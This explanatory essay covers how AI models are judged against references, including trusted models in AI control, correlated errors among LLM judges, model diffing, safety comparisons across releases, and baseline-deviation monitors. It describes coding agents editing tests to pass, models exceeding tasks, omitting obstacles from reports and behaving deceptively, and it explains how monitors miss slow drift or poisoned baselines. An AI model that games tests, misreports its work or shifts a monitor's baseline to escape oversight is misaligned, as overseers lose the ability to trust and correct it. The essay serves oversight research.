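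Suppose the coding agent earns 1 whenever the tests pass and 0 otherwise, so fixing the bug and editing the test score the same. For any positive β, however small, the optimum keeps their original odds of six to one, or 86% fixes and 14% edits. At β = 0, every mixture of the two is equally good, including one that only edits tests, so the objective doesn't determine which mixture training will reach. Sinha and colleagues' analysis of reward-maximizing learners suggests that the more common behaviour tends to become more dominant, so training would probably favour whichever the agent did more often at the start, whether fixing bugs or editing tests.

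The reference therefore still influences training when developers drop the penalty, but its influence is harder to see. A penalty lets developers name the reference, state how strongly it constrains the policy and calculate the optimum. Without one, the strength of the constraint depends on the learning rate, the number of steps and the order of tasks, which developers normally choose for other reasons. The constraint may be strong where the reward gives no signal and almost absent where the reward favours new behaviour.

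Developers who drop the penalty can still measure how far the model moves from the original. Lambert shows a run with an OLMo model in which β was zero but the software kept recording the divergence from the original, which rose and then fluctuated while the reward climbed. A similar record would have shown the coding agent's drift over three resets, and would have required only keeping one old model and running it on a sample of responses. The divergence alone would not have shown that the agent was editing tests.

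## Judging a model by comparison with a trusted or earlier model

An old model kept to measure drift during training can also serve as a reference afterwards. When developers decide how far to rely on a new model and whether to release it, they compare it with another model, such as an earlier release or a weaker model they call trusted.

### What "trusted" means

AI control is the study of how to use AI systems safely even if they might be working against their developers. In this field, a trusted model is usually one that developers think is too weak to deceive them deliberately. This is a judgement about ability, and if it is correct, developers can rely on the model for some purposes without first establishing its aims.

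The word "trusted" suggests more than an inability to deceive. A trusted model can still give bad advice, overlook errors or agree with a mistaken user, because none of these requires deception. A weak coding agent that edits the failing test one time in ten, and openly reports the edit, counts as trusted in this sense, but its weakness is no reason to treat its behaviour as a standard. Developers also infer this weakness from tests, so they need to repeat the tests when they update the model or give it new tools.

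Developers compare a model with a trusted or earlier one for several reasons. A trusted model can read and score far more of a stronger model's work than people could. Comparison with an earlier release helps testers identify what has changed and concentrate on it. If developers have already argued that the earlier release is safe, a comparison may also let them extend that argument to its successor.

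### What a difference can show

Suppose a new coding agent replaces an old one. The old agent edits the failing test in 10% of runs, and in one run in a million it asks the user what the test should check. The table gives the KL divergence of the new agent from the old one after each of three possible changes, with the probabilities of all other behaviors staying in the same proportion to one another.

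| New agent's behaviour | Divergence in nats | Effect on the user |
|---|---|---|
| Still edits the test in 10% of runs | 0 | As bad as before |
| Edits the test in 26% of runs | 0.10 | Worse |
| Asks the user in 30% of runs | 3.5 | Better |

The shared fault produces no difference, and the useful new habit produces a difference more than thirty times larger than the harmful change does. Developers can use differences to decide where to look, but someone still has to judge whether each change is good, which requires a standard other than the old agent.

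Comparisons do have an advantage over single scores, because some errors in the test cancel. Let a grader catch a share s of edited tests and wrongly flag a share f of honest runs. An agent that edits tests at rate p then gets a measured rate of s·p + f·(1 − p), and the measured difference between two agents is

(s − f)·(p₂ − p₁).

With s = 0.8 and f = 0.1, agents that edit 10% and 12% of the time get measured rates of 17% and 18.4%. Both figures are far too high, but the difference of 1.4 points has the right sign and roughly the right size. The errors cancel this way only if s and f are the same for both agents, and there is evidence that they differ between agents when the grader is a language model.

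### Mistakes that models share

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measures how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. It uses existing answers to multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards, Hugging Face's and Stanford's Helm.

| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer, average pair | Expected by chance |
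|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |

Every pair on the first leaderboard and 97.5% of pairs on the second agreed more often than they would by chance. Models from the same company or with the same architecture shared more errors, but so did accurate models in general. In Kim and colleagues' regression on the Helm data, two models from different companies, each one standard deviation more accurate than average, would agree on about 74% of the questions they both got wrong, compared with 60% for two average models.

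Some of this agreement may come from errors in the answer key. If the key is wrong, two models that both give the right answer are counted as making the same mistake, and such questions make up a larger share of a more accurate model's apparent errors. But the overlap can also reveal an unsuspected relationship. A model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, though the researchers knew of no publicly stated link between them. A developer who used one to check the other would have had almost no independent check.

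The researchers then used the most accurate model from each provider as a judge and marked other models' answers correct when they matched the judge's. Each judge overstated the accuracy of weaker models, especially those from its own provider, and understated the accuracy of stronger ones.

Suppose a judge scores models by how often their answers match its own, and the judge is right on 80% of questions with four options. A second model is right on 60%, and its errors include every question the judge gets wrong. If the two give the same wrong answer on 60% of the questions the judge gets wrong, the second model scores 60% + 0.6 × 20% = 72%. With independent errors, it would score about 51%. A model that is right on 95% of questions, errs only where the judge does, and matches the judge's wrong answers at the same 60% rate scores 80% + 0.6 × 5% = 83%. A perfect model scores 80%, lower than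 this flawed model, because it never matches the judge's mistakes.

This limits what a trusted model can judge. Developers trust it because it is weak, but it can't recognise better answers in the areas where it is weak. The example is harder than the usual case, since a judge can often check a worked solution to a problem it could not have solved. But checking helps only if the judge uses the right criterion. A judge that counts any passing test as a success will rate an agent that edits the test to make it pass higher than one that honestly reports failure.

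Adding more judges helps less when their errors are correlated. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 firms that each used a randomly chosen language model to rank job applicants and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with the 0.3% expected if the 20 rankings were random and independent. Some of this overlap is legitimate, because good judges should agree about a poor applicant, but the models' errors were also correlated. Measured against human ratings of the same applications, the errors of two models of average accuracy from different companies had a correlation of about 0.65.

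### Judges that favour similar models

Developers often avoid letting a model grade itself by choosing a different one as the judge. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, tested whether that is enough. They first needed a measure of similarity that does not rise merely because two models are both accurate. Theirs, called CAPA, is

κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp).

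Here c_obs is the probability that two models' answers match when each model draws one from its own distribution, and c_exp is the same probability for two independent models with the same accuracies, so κ is zero for independent models. On questions with four options, two independent models that are each right 80% of the time would agree on 0.8² + 0.2²/3, or about 65.3%, of questions. If the real pair agrees on 80%, κ is (0.80 − 0.653)/(1 − 0.653), or about 0.42.

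The researchers gave 39 models 8,707 hard questions, each in multiple-choice and free-text form. They used the multiple-choice answers to calculate each model's similarity to each of nine judges. The judges then marked the free-text answers right or wrong without seeing the correct ones. Judges tended to mark more answers right for models more similar to them, with an average correlation of 0.84. Accuracy explains part of this, because less accurate models also resemble a capable judge less. With accuracy held constant, the correlation fell to between 0.35 and 0.65 but remained statistically significant for every judge.

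The effect was large enough to reverse the ranking of two models. As a judge, Qwen 2.5 72B marked 71% of Qwen 2.5 7B's answers correct and 67% of Llama 3.1 70B's. On the multiple-choice questions, Qwen 7B was right 41% of the time and Llama 51%.

In a release decision, the grader's error rates s and f can therefore differ between the two models being compared. If the new model resembles the grader more than the old model does, it can score higher even if its answers are no better.

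Goel and colleagues also found that when a weaker model serves as the reference for training a stronger one, the stronger model improves less if the two are similar. Models of 1–3 billion parameters labelled training data for models of 7–9 billion, in 12 pairings on 15 tasks. On average, the larger models' accuracy rose by 7.4 points from 75.1%, which put them above their teachers. They gained more on tasks where student and teacher had made different mistakes, and the correlation between similarity and gain was −0.85, or −0.35 after allowing for the gap in accuracy.

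They also sorted 130 models by accuracy into five groups and compared each model's mistakes with those of models from other developers in the same group. Mistakes were more similar in the more accurate groups. If this trend continues, AI judges will become more likely to share the faults of the models they evaluate, while developers rely on these judges more because people find the faults harder to detect.

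All these results are correlations. To prove that similarity causes favouritism, researchers would have to make a model less similar to its judge without making it less capable, and nobody knows how to do that reliably. The models are also several generations old, and their similarity was measured on multiple-choice questions. Two models that make the same mistakes on these questions, like confusing the same historical dates, may not share a tendency to edit tests. The case for shared misbehaviour rests more on how flaws enter a reference, through common pretraining data and training on other models' outputs.

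### What model diffing can find

Comparing models' answers covers only the situations that somebody thought to test. In model diffing, researchers study what changed between two versions of a model, usually before and after fine-tuning, and often examine the inside of the network. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of AI models, gives reward hacking and sycophancy as examples of concerning behaviours that arise during fine-tuning and that model diffing might reveal.

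One common tool is the crosscoder. Researchers run the same text through the old and new models and record their activations, the numbers that a network computes internally. They then train a separate, simpler network to reconstruct both sets of activations from a shared list of features, only a few of which are active at once. Each feature has one vector for the old model's activations and another for the new model's. If the old model's vector is close to zero and the new model's is not, the feature is probably new. If the two vectors are about equal, fine-tuning did not change the feature.

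Ordinary crosscoders work poorly when fine-tuning changes only a narrow behaviour, presumably because most of what they reconstruct is common to both versions of the model. *Delta-Crosscoder* (Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues, 2026) changes the training objective to prioritise directions that differ between the versions. The researchers tested the method on ten deliberately altered models of 1–9 billion parameters. Some had learned false facts or a secret word to hint at, and others had become broadly misaligned or picked up a trait from unrelated data. The method found the directions responsible for the new behaviours, and the researchers could use these directions to reduce the behaviours. It outperformed methods based on a comparable feature dictionary but only matched a method that used none.

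This is a good test of whether diffing can find a planted change, because the researchers knew what the change was. Normal post-training changes many things at once, and nobody has a list of them to check the results against. A feature that appears only after fine-tuning may also reflect the new text rather than the new model. The survey describes a way to separate the two. Researchers train a feature dictionary on the old model with old text, then continue training it on the old model with new text, the new model with old text, and finally the new model with new text. They attribute a feature to fine-tuning only if it appears in the last stage and in none of the earlier ones.

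Other methods avoid feature dictionaries. *Diff Mining* (2026) compares the scores that the two versions give to every possible next token. Even on unrelated text, small shifts in these scores can reveal what fine-tuning taught, which helps when the behaviour appears only in rare situations. *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models* (Goel, Kim and colleagues, 2025; not the group that measured similarity) trains an add-on that makes a fine-tuned model describe how it has changed. The paper demonstrates this on hidden behaviours and newly learned facts.

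None of these methods is designed to find a flaw that both versions have. A crosscoder may contain a feature for editing tests, but if the feature has the same direction and strength in both models, a search for differences will miss it. For example, the model that Tice and colleagues pretrained on ordinary web text still often chose the bad action after post-training. Diffing it against its base model might show what post-training improved, but not where the remaining bad choices came from.

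Developers would need a comparison model without that fault for it to show up as a difference. Tice and colleagues had something close, the model pretrained partly on documents about well-behaved AI. For a frontier model, a second pretraining run would be extremely expensive. Developers can more easily compare the new model with its base or its predecessor, but those are the models most likely to share its faults.

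### Safety results relative to a predecessor

Developers publish such comparisons in the model cards and system cards that accompany a release. Google's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* reports automated safety results as percentage changes, including +0.11% for safety across languages (which Google labels non-egregious), −0.33% for image-to-text safety, and −0.08% for unjustified refusals.

Readers cannot tell whether changes this small are reassuring without knowing the starting level. If these are percentage points, a rise of 0.11 would more than double a violation rate of 0.1% but barely change a rate of 20%, which would itself be alarming. Google also warns that the results are not directly comparable with those in earlier Gemini cards because it has improved its evaluations. Readers therefore cannot add up the changes in successive cards to see how far the latest model has moved from the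 first.

OpenAI's recent models form a longer chain of comparisons. OpenAI compared GPT-5.6 with GPT-5.5, and its safety overview of GPT-6 Astra compares that model with GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) uses GPT-6 Astra as its baseline. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz quotes and criticises the card's main points in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026).

| Model | Compared with | Reported result | Released? |
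|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | GPT-5.5 | More inclined to go beyond what the user intended in coding tasks | Yes |
| GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol | Safer answers to challenging requests, without more needless refusals | Yes |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | Its predecessor | Worse at staying within its authorised task and at reporting its actions | No |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | GPT-6 Astra | Similar on most alignment tests, but more likely to omit known obstacles from its reports | Yes |

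GPT-6.1 Astra was due out in October 2026. OpenAI scrapped the release over concerns its researchers raised during internal testing (CNA, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*, 2026). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model fell short of the company's standards (The News International, *OpenAI cancels new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety tests*, 2026). *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that the model showed what OpenAI considered high levels of deception, and that it would go beyond its instructions without checking back.

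The bar that the model had to meet may have been partly a comparison with its predecessor, though the word suggests a written standard. *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that Jain also said the model had done worse than its predecessor on two evaluations. Still, a strict rule of "no worse than the last model" can't explain all four decisions, because OpenAI released GPT-5.6 and GPT-6.2 Astra even though each did worse than its predecessor in some respect. The company must have judged how much worse was acceptable, or how bad the behaviour was in itself, and either judgement needs a standard beyond the predecessor's performance. Outsiders can check only the comparison unless the developer publishes that standard.

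Any doubts about the earlier model also apply to a model judged by comparison with it. Six days after publishing its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added a warning that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings". When the next card reports similar results, the same warning applies to them.

Whether a judgement of an earlier model carries over to a new one also depends on how capable the new model is. Anthropic could plausibly extend its judgement of Claude Fable 5 to Claude Opus 5 because it found the new model no more capable overall. This is harder to do for GPT-6.2 Astra, because it is the first model OpenAI has released that meets the company's "High" threshold for AI self-improvement, and the same faults could now do more damage. OpenAI therefore added safeguards instead of relying on the comparison alone.

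Mowshowitz argues that similar scores mean OpenAI is "losing ground", because tests become more misleading and the challenge gets harder as models improve. OpenAI's own findings give this some support, since GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising evaluations than GPT-6 Astra did. In a hypothetical case, two models misbehave only when they do not recognise a test, and the old model recognises 20% of tests while the new one recognises 60%. If both misbehave in 4% of all tests, their misbehaviour rates in the tests they do not recognise are 4%/0.8 = 5% for the old model and 4%/0.4 = 10% for the new one.

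### "No worse than the last model" over several releases

A reasonable argument for the comparative rule is that if people will go on using the old model anyway, replacing it with one that is no worse does not add to the harm. This assumes they will use the new model in the same way and no more often. If a better coding agent still edits tests in 0.1% of runs, but people run it 50 million times a month instead of one million, the number of runs with edited tests rises from 1,000 to 50,000 a month.

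Even when models are used in the same way, a comparison rule that developers apply perfectly lets a fault persist indefinitely. If an agent edits tests 10% of the time, any number of successors can do the same, and each will pass the comparison.

In practice, comparisons are noisy, so the rule permits a gradual decline. Suppose each new agent edits tests two percentage points more often than the last, so the rate rises from 10% to 20% over five releases. Developers run the old and new agents 1,000 times each, with fresh runs for every comparison, and object only if the increase is statistically significant at the usual 5% level. They have about a 30% chance of noticing the first increase and a 21% chance of noticing the last. The chance that all five releases pass is about 24%. If they had compared the fifth agent with the original, the same number of runs would almost certainly have revealed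 the doubling.

A rule that covers several tests can fail even when the test results contain no noise. In this invented series, each agent has lower failure rates than the previous one on two of three tests.

| Agent | Edits tests | Exceeds its task | Omits obstacles |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Second | 9% | 9% | 14% |
| Third | 13% | 8% | 13% |
| Fourth | 12% | 14% | 12% |

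Every release improves on its predecessor in most respects, yet the fourth agent is worse than the first on all three tests. Requiring each release to be no worse on any test would prevent this, but one trivial decline would then block a model that is far safer overall. Developers who want to allow some declines have to say which ones matter and how large they may be. They can also compare each release with the first agent, which would expose the decline here, but not a fault that the first agent already had.

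## Monitors that flag departures from a recorded baseline

After an agent is deployed, developers can keep checking it with a baseline-deviation monitor, which compares the agent's behaviour with a log of how it normally behaves.

### Building a monitor

Developers have to decide on five parts. The last column gives an invented design for the coding agent.

| Part | What developers decide | Coding agent |
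|---|---|---|
| Baseline data | Which period or which runs count as normal | All runs in the first month |
| Features | What to record about each run | Files read, files changed, tools called |
| Distance measure | How to turn many differences into one number | Standard deviations from the average |
| Threshold | How large a distance raises an alarm | Three standard deviations |
| Update rule | Whether and when new data enter the baseline | Add each new day and drop the oldest |

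The features a monitor records limit what it can detect. If it only counts changed files, it can't distinguish correcting a test from sabotaging one, because both change one file. Recording the full text of every change would separate the two, but then almost every run would differ from all earlier ones.

The distance measure matters because features are related. Suppose that the number of files the agent reads and the number it changes usually rise and fall together, with a correlation of 0.9. A run two standard deviations above average on both counts is probably just a large job. A run that is two above on reading and two below on changing is much odder, although neither count is further from its average. The Mahalanobis distance takes this into account. For a list of features x, with averages μ and covariance matrix Σ, it is

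d(x) = √( (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ) ).

The large job has a distance of 2.1 and the odd run a distance of 8.9.

A lower threshold catches more departures but raises more false alarms, which add up when a monitor checks many features separately. With 100 independent features and a false-alarm rate of 0.1% on each, nearly 10% of ordinary runs set off at least one alarm.

### From user accounts to AI agents

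Dorothy Denning published the general design in 1987 as a way to detect intruders on computer systems. Her model keeps profiles of users' past activity, compares each new log entry with the matching profile, reports anomalies and updates the profile when necessary. Denning assumed that people who misuse a system will use it abnormally. Because the model doesn't depend on the type of intrusion, it can in principle detect an attack that nobody has seen before.

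NIDES, a later monitor from the research institute SRI, compares each user's recent activity with a historical profile. According to slides from SRI, it updates the profile every day and ages the older data. The slides also list the method's weaknesses. An impostor may escape notice in the account of someone whose behaviour is erratic. When legitimate users habitually abuse their access, the abuse is "normal" for them. Anyone can also defeat the monitor by moving slowly to a new norm.

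An AI agent is more like the legitimate user than the impostor, because its developers gave it access and its own actions make up the baseline.

Researchers now apply the same idea to the sequence of tools an agent calls. *TraceAegis* (2025) describes a monitor that checks whether the calls follow an expected sequence and whether they make sense together. For example, an agent that refunds a customer before looking up the order would fail the first check. An agent that looks up one customer's order and then refunds a different customer would pass the first check but fail the second.

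*TrajAD* (2026) presents a monitor that checks a run in progress and stops the run before the next step if it finds an anomaly. The researchers trained it on correct runs and on copies into which they had introduced errors, and it detected and located anomalies better than general-purpose models did. Someone had to decide which runs were correct and what counted as an error. A log of ordinary use has no such standard, so this is not purely a baseline monitor.

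### Unusual and harmful behaviour

Whether behaviour is unusual and whether it is harmful are separate matters, as the coding agent's possible responses to a failing test show.

| | Harmless | Harmful |
|---|---|---|
| **Usual** | Fixes the bug | Edits the test so that it passes |
| **Unusual** | Asks the user what the test should check | Copies the user's program to a public website |

A baseline monitor flags any behavior that departs from the recorded baseline, whether or not its operators want to stop that behavior, and misses unwanted behavior that the baseline already contains. It will therefore raise an alarm if a new version of the model starts asking useful questions, but not if the new version edits tests as often as the old one did.

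US government guidance on AI agents distinguishes unusual actions from breaches of an operator's controls. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), from NIST, NSA and CISA, covers what it calls super intelligence (SI) agents. It defines a "control incident" as an agent taking "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise the policies, controls or security measures its operator has imposed. The definition doesn't mention whether the action is unusual. Monitoring for unexpected activity is one of the ten practices the guidance recommends, so an unusual action is a reason to investigate, but it counts as an incident only if it compromises those measures.

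The agencies also advise developers to design security controls assuming that agents will often find and exploit vulnerabilities and misconfigurations. If agents do this, any baseline built from ordinary use will include these exploits.

A written standard covers this case. NIST, NSA and CISA recommend telling agents the limits of their task and, where possible, restricting their network access to a strict list of approved destinations. An agent that contacts an unlisted address then breaks the rule, however often it has done so before. SRI likewise suggests adding prohibitions to a statistical monitor, such as a rule against more than three failed logins.

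Rules have the opposite weakness, because they cover only what somebody thought to forbid. This is the best argument for also keeping a baseline monitor. Even if nobody wrote a rule against copying programs to public websites, the monitor could catch the agent doing it, as long as the agent had rarely done it before.

### Rare harms and false alarms

Even when harmful actions are unusual, a monitor may raise so many false alarms that the real ones are hard to find. Suppose a company's agents take a million actions a day, of which 10 are harmful. The monitor detects 90% of harmful actions and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless ones. It will raise about 9 true alarms and 1,000 false ones a day, so fewer than one alarm in a hundred is real. If a person needs five minutes to check each alarm, checking them all takes about 84 hours of work a day.

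This is an example of the base-rate fallacy, the mistake of judging an alarm by the monitor's accuracy without considering how rare the harm is. Axelsson shows in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* that, under reasonable assumptions, the false-alarm rate is what limits an intrusion detector's performance. In the example, reducing false alarms would help far more than detecting every harmful action, which would add only one true alarm a day.

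| False-alarm rate | True alarms a day | False alarms a day | Share of alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9 | 1,000 | 0.9% |
| 0.01% | 9 | 100 | 8% |
| 0.001% | 9 | 10 | 47% |

For half of all alarms to be true, the monitor could wrongly flag only about one harmless action in 110,000. Agents often do new things for good reasons, so that rate will be hard to reach with a monitor that looks only for unusual actions.

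A second monitor can check the first one's alarms. If it keeps 90% of the true alarms and only 1% of the false ones, about 8 true and 10 false alarms remain. But it can reach those rates only if it doesn't make the same mistakes as the first. Two monitors that measure distance from the same baseline are likely to flag the same harmless actions.

### Unusual internal reasons

A log of actions may look normal even if the agent had an unusual reason for them. For example, a report that all tests pass looks the same whether the agent fixed the bug or found a way around the test. Mechanistic anomaly detection, which Paul Christiano described in 2022, is a way to check whether a model produced an output for the usual internal reasons. Researchers don't need to understand those reasons. They record what happens inside the network on trusted examples, fit a statistical description to the recordings,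 and flag later cases that fall far outside it.

*Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) reports an early test of such a monitor. The researchers trained models to answer correctly when a prompt mentioned Alice and to use a faulty rule of thumb when it mentioned Bob. They trained small classifiers, called probes, to read an answer from each layer of the network and combined the readings into one list of numbers per question. They fitted a normal distribution to the lists for Alice's easy questions and used the Mahalanobis distance from it to tell Bob's hard questions from Alice's. The detector's training data included no examples of Bob's behaviour.

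In that design, a detector could do well just by noticing that the prompt did not mention Alice. To correct this, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, replaced each name with 16 similar ones and used different names for fitting the detectors and for testing them. In one comparison using Mistral 7B, this made detection harder, or at least no easier, on every task except modular addition. Some of the earlier success had therefore probably come from recognising the name.

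They fine-tuned two models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, on each task and tried many kinds of detector. The trusted data were correctly answered questions from the easiest quarter, and the test questions came from the hardest quarter. The results below are AUROC scores. AUROC is the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen anomalous case higher than a randomly chosen normal one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

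| Task | Mistral, average of detectors | Mistral, best detector | Llama, average of detectors | Llama, best detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.864 | 1.000 | 0.932 | 1.000 |
| Squaring | 0.962 | 0.976 | 0.971 | 1.000 |
| City populations | 0.909 | 0.987 | 0.494 | 0.581 |
| Sentiment of a text | 0.488 | 0.760 | 0.528 | 0.741 |

Detection worked well on arithmetic and unreliably elsewhere. Detection scores for Llama were also near chance on three other tasks, but they are little evidence against the detectors, because Llama had not learned to behave differently for the two groups of names. Llama had learned the difference on city populations and sentiment, and the detectors still mostly missed it. A developer without labelled anomalies could not have chosen the best detector for each task in advance, so the averages are a better guide to what to expect.

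Johnston and colleagues also found that detectors can flag unusual inputs even when the model does nothing harmful. Mistral did not properly learn the faulty rule for modular addition, yet detectors on that task averaged an AUROC of 0.878, so they were responding to something about the prompts even though the model's behaviour hardly differed. Detectors were also nearly as good at flagging Bob's prompts when the faulty rule gave the right answer. For the best detector on Mistral, the AUROC was 0.926 on questions where the two rules agreed and 0.964 where they disagreed. The method is meant to flag right answers reached by a bad rule, since these are still worth knowing about, but this means that many alarms will concern correct answers.

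That detector's overall average AUROC was 0.936, which is too low for rare harms. If the scores of normal and anomalous cases follow Gaussian distributions with equal spread, a detector with that AUROC catches only about 17% of anomalies at a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. Catching 90% at that rate would require an AUROC of about 0.999. The detector also had access to the unlabelled test cases before scoring them. To catch an anomaly the first time it appeared, a detector would have to be fitted only to trusted data, and the best average among such detectors for Mistral was 0.852.

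Combining detectors did not solve the problem. The standard activation-based detector's scores correlated at 0.97 and 0.99 with those of two other activation-based detectors. Detectors based on how much each part of the network affected the answer were more independent, with a correlation of 0.60 in one comparison, but simply merging the two kinds did not improve performance. Johnston and colleagues conclude that the methods may be useful in low-stakes settings but need to improve before anyone relies on them in high-stakes ones. The models are small and now old, and the tasks are artificial, so the results are better evidence that performance varies by task than evidence of how well the method would work on a current agent.

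All these tests depend on strong assumptions about the trusted data. Someone has to know that the model answered the trusted questions for good reasons. The researchers knew this because they had built the faulty rule themselves. Normal reasoning on hard questions also has to resemble normal reasoning on easy ones. In the science questions, more than 99% of answers were "true" for the easy questions and "false" for the hard ones, and Mistral's detectors averaged only 0.524. Detectors scored much higher on the questions about city populations, which had a similar imbalance, so such a shift does not always ruin detection.

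For the coding agent, developers would need runs in which they had confirmed that the agent repaired the program honestly. Its ordinary successful runs would be unsuitable because the agent edited the tests in some of them.

### Slow drift

A monitor's update rule determines whether it notices gradual change. Suppose that an agent takes 10,000 actions a day and that 1% of them show a fault the monitor can count. By chance alone, the daily rate varies with a standard deviation of

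√(0.01 × 0.99 / 10,000) ≈ 0.001,

or 0.1 percentage points. With a threshold of three standard deviations, a monitor with a fixed baseline raises an alarm when the rate exceeds about 1.3%.

Now suppose the fault rate rises by 0.2 points a day. The table compares this monitor with one that checks each day against the day before. The difference between two days varies more than a single day's rate does, and the last column allows for this.

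| Day | Fault rate | Distance from the fixed baseline, in standard deviations | Distance from the day before, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2% | 2.0 | 1.4 |
| 2 | 1.4% | 4.0 | 1.2 |
| 10 | 3.0% | 20 | 0.8 |
| 45 | 10.0% | 90 | 0.5 |

The monitor with a fixed baseline triggers on the second day. The monitor that compares each day with the day before never triggers, even after the fault rate has risen tenfold, and each increase looks less significant than the last. Resetting the reference policy during training hides drift in the same way.

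These figures assume that each day's rate falls exactly on the trend. With random variation, the daily comparison would have about a 5% chance of raising an alarm on the first day and a smaller chance on each later day. Operators might well dismiss such an alarm, because the next day's comparison would probably look normal. Comparison against the fixed baseline would almost certainly have raised an alarm by the third day.

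A monitor that compares each day with the average of the previous 30 would also catch this drift on the second day, but it could still miss a slower one. If the rate rose by only 0.01 points a day, the 30-day average would stay about 0.16 points behind it, well within the threshold of 0.3. The fault rate could pass 4.6% after a year without an alarm, whereas a monitor using the fixed baseline would raise one after about 30 days.

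SRI suggests testing for trends, among other remedies. Fitting a straight line to 30 days of data would reveal even the slower rise, because a slope of 0.01 points a day is more than four times its standard error. But if the rate levels off at 5%, there is no longer a trend to find, and a moving baseline will soon rise to 5% too, so the monitor will not flag that rate as a departure.

### When legitimate use changes

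A fixed baseline avoids these problems but becomes outdated when people start using the agent differently. Suppose the monitor counts changes to test files, which happen in 1% of actions, and a new group of users starts asking the agent to write more tests. If these legitimate requests raise the rate to 1.5%, the new rate is five standard deviations above the baseline, and the monitor will raise an alarm almost every day until somebody intervenes.

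When a harmless rise triggers the alarm, operators can ignore the alarm or raise the threshold, but either choice also hides a harmful rise of the same size. They can instead investigate the change, record why it is acceptable and adopt a new baseline. This takes more work, but operators then judge the new behaviour itself, whereas a moving baseline adjusts to it without any such judgement.

A monitor with a fixed baseline detects smaller changes as use increases. With a baseline rate of 1% and a million actions a day, three standard deviations is only 0.03 percentage points, so a rise to 1.04% would trigger an alarm even though the change may be too small to matter. A statistical threshold identifies changes that chance is unlikely to explain, and developers have to decide separately how large a change is worth acting on.

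Developers can use both a moving baseline to catch sudden changes and a fixed one to measure the total change since the last review. If only the fixed baseline triggers an alert, behaviour has shifted gradually, and someone should find out why before accepting the change.

### Protecting the baseline data

Whoever supplies the data for a baseline, whether the original data or later updates, can influence what the monitor treats as normal. Most work on protecting baselines assumes that the original data are sound and concentrates on the updates.

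Kloft and Laskov (2010), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, studied a monitor for web traffic that uses the average of past requests as its baseline and flags any request too far from that average. They proved that if the monitor keeps only a fixed number of requests, and somebody controls all the incoming data, the amount of data needed to shift the baseline grows only in proportion to the size of the shift. Nelson and Joseph had earlier found that the amount grows exponentially if the monitor keeps every request. Keeping every request is therefore much safer, but it also makes the monitor slow to adapt to legitimate change.

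The danger is smaller when no attacker controls much of the data. Kloft and Laskov used real web requests and 20 types of attack to calculate what share of the traffic an attacker would have to supply before the monitor accepted a given attack as normal. The share ranged from 5.5% to 15.2%. When they simulated the attack with the highest figure, it failed with 14% of the traffic and succeeded with 16%, which agrees well with the calculated 15.2%.

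Kloft and Laskov also propose watching the false-alarm rate. A baseline that moves towards harmful behaviour tends to move away from ordinary behaviour, so harmless requests start to set off alarms. The monitor can hold back new data, for example for a day, until there is enough to estimate the false-alarm rate, and stop updating the baseline if the rate passes a limit. They proved that limiting both the false-alarm rate and anyone's share of the traffic limits how far the baseline can shift. In their setting, the monitor normally raised false alarms on 0.1% of requests, and a limit of 0.5% was high enough that the check would not keep interrupting the operators over small disturbances.

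These measurements are from web traffic in 2010, and the limit on how much of the data one party can supply doesn't carry over easily to AI agents. Supplying 15% of a popular website's traffic may be expensive because the site has many visitors. An agent with its own profile supplies all of that profile's data. SRI suggests group profiles as a remedy for drift, and these would reduce each agent's share to about 5% in a group of 20. But if all 20 run the same model, a change in that model affects all of them at once, and the group's baseline moves as easily as a single agent's would.

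The check on false alarms carries over better, because developers can run the monitor on a fixed set of examples that the agent did not produce and cannot change. If the monitor starts flagging honest repairs in that set after its baseline is updated from the agent's recent logs, what counts as normal has shifted. People have to choose the examples and confirm that they are acceptable, and the check can reveal only shifts that affect the kinds of behaviour in the set. For example, the baseline could come to include more edited tests without changing the false-alarm rate, because the monitor would still accept every honest repair.

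## How a reference can be tested and chosen

The most direct way to test a reference is to sample from it and count how often it does something unacceptable. If a coding agent edits failing tests 10% of the time, developers will see it happen within a few dozen runs. Rare faults take far more samples to detect, and the number depends on what the developers want to use the reference for.

### The rule of three

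Suppose a quantilizer with q = 0.01 must exhibit a behaviour in fewer than one in 10,000 decisions. The quantilizer can make the behaviour at most 1/q = 100 times as frequent as it is in the base distribution, so the bound guarantees this only if the base rate is below one in a million.

If the true rate is p, the probability that n independent samples contain no case of the behaviour is (1 − p)^n. To rule out a rate of p with 95% confidence, developers need a clean run so long that it would happen only 5% of the time at that rate:

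(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p.

The approximation holds because ln 0.05 is about −3 and ln(1 − p) is about −p when p is small. Statisticians call it the rule of three. For a rate of one in a million, it requires about three million samples, none of which show the behaviour. If one sample does show it, the developers need about 4.7 million in total to reach the same conclusion.

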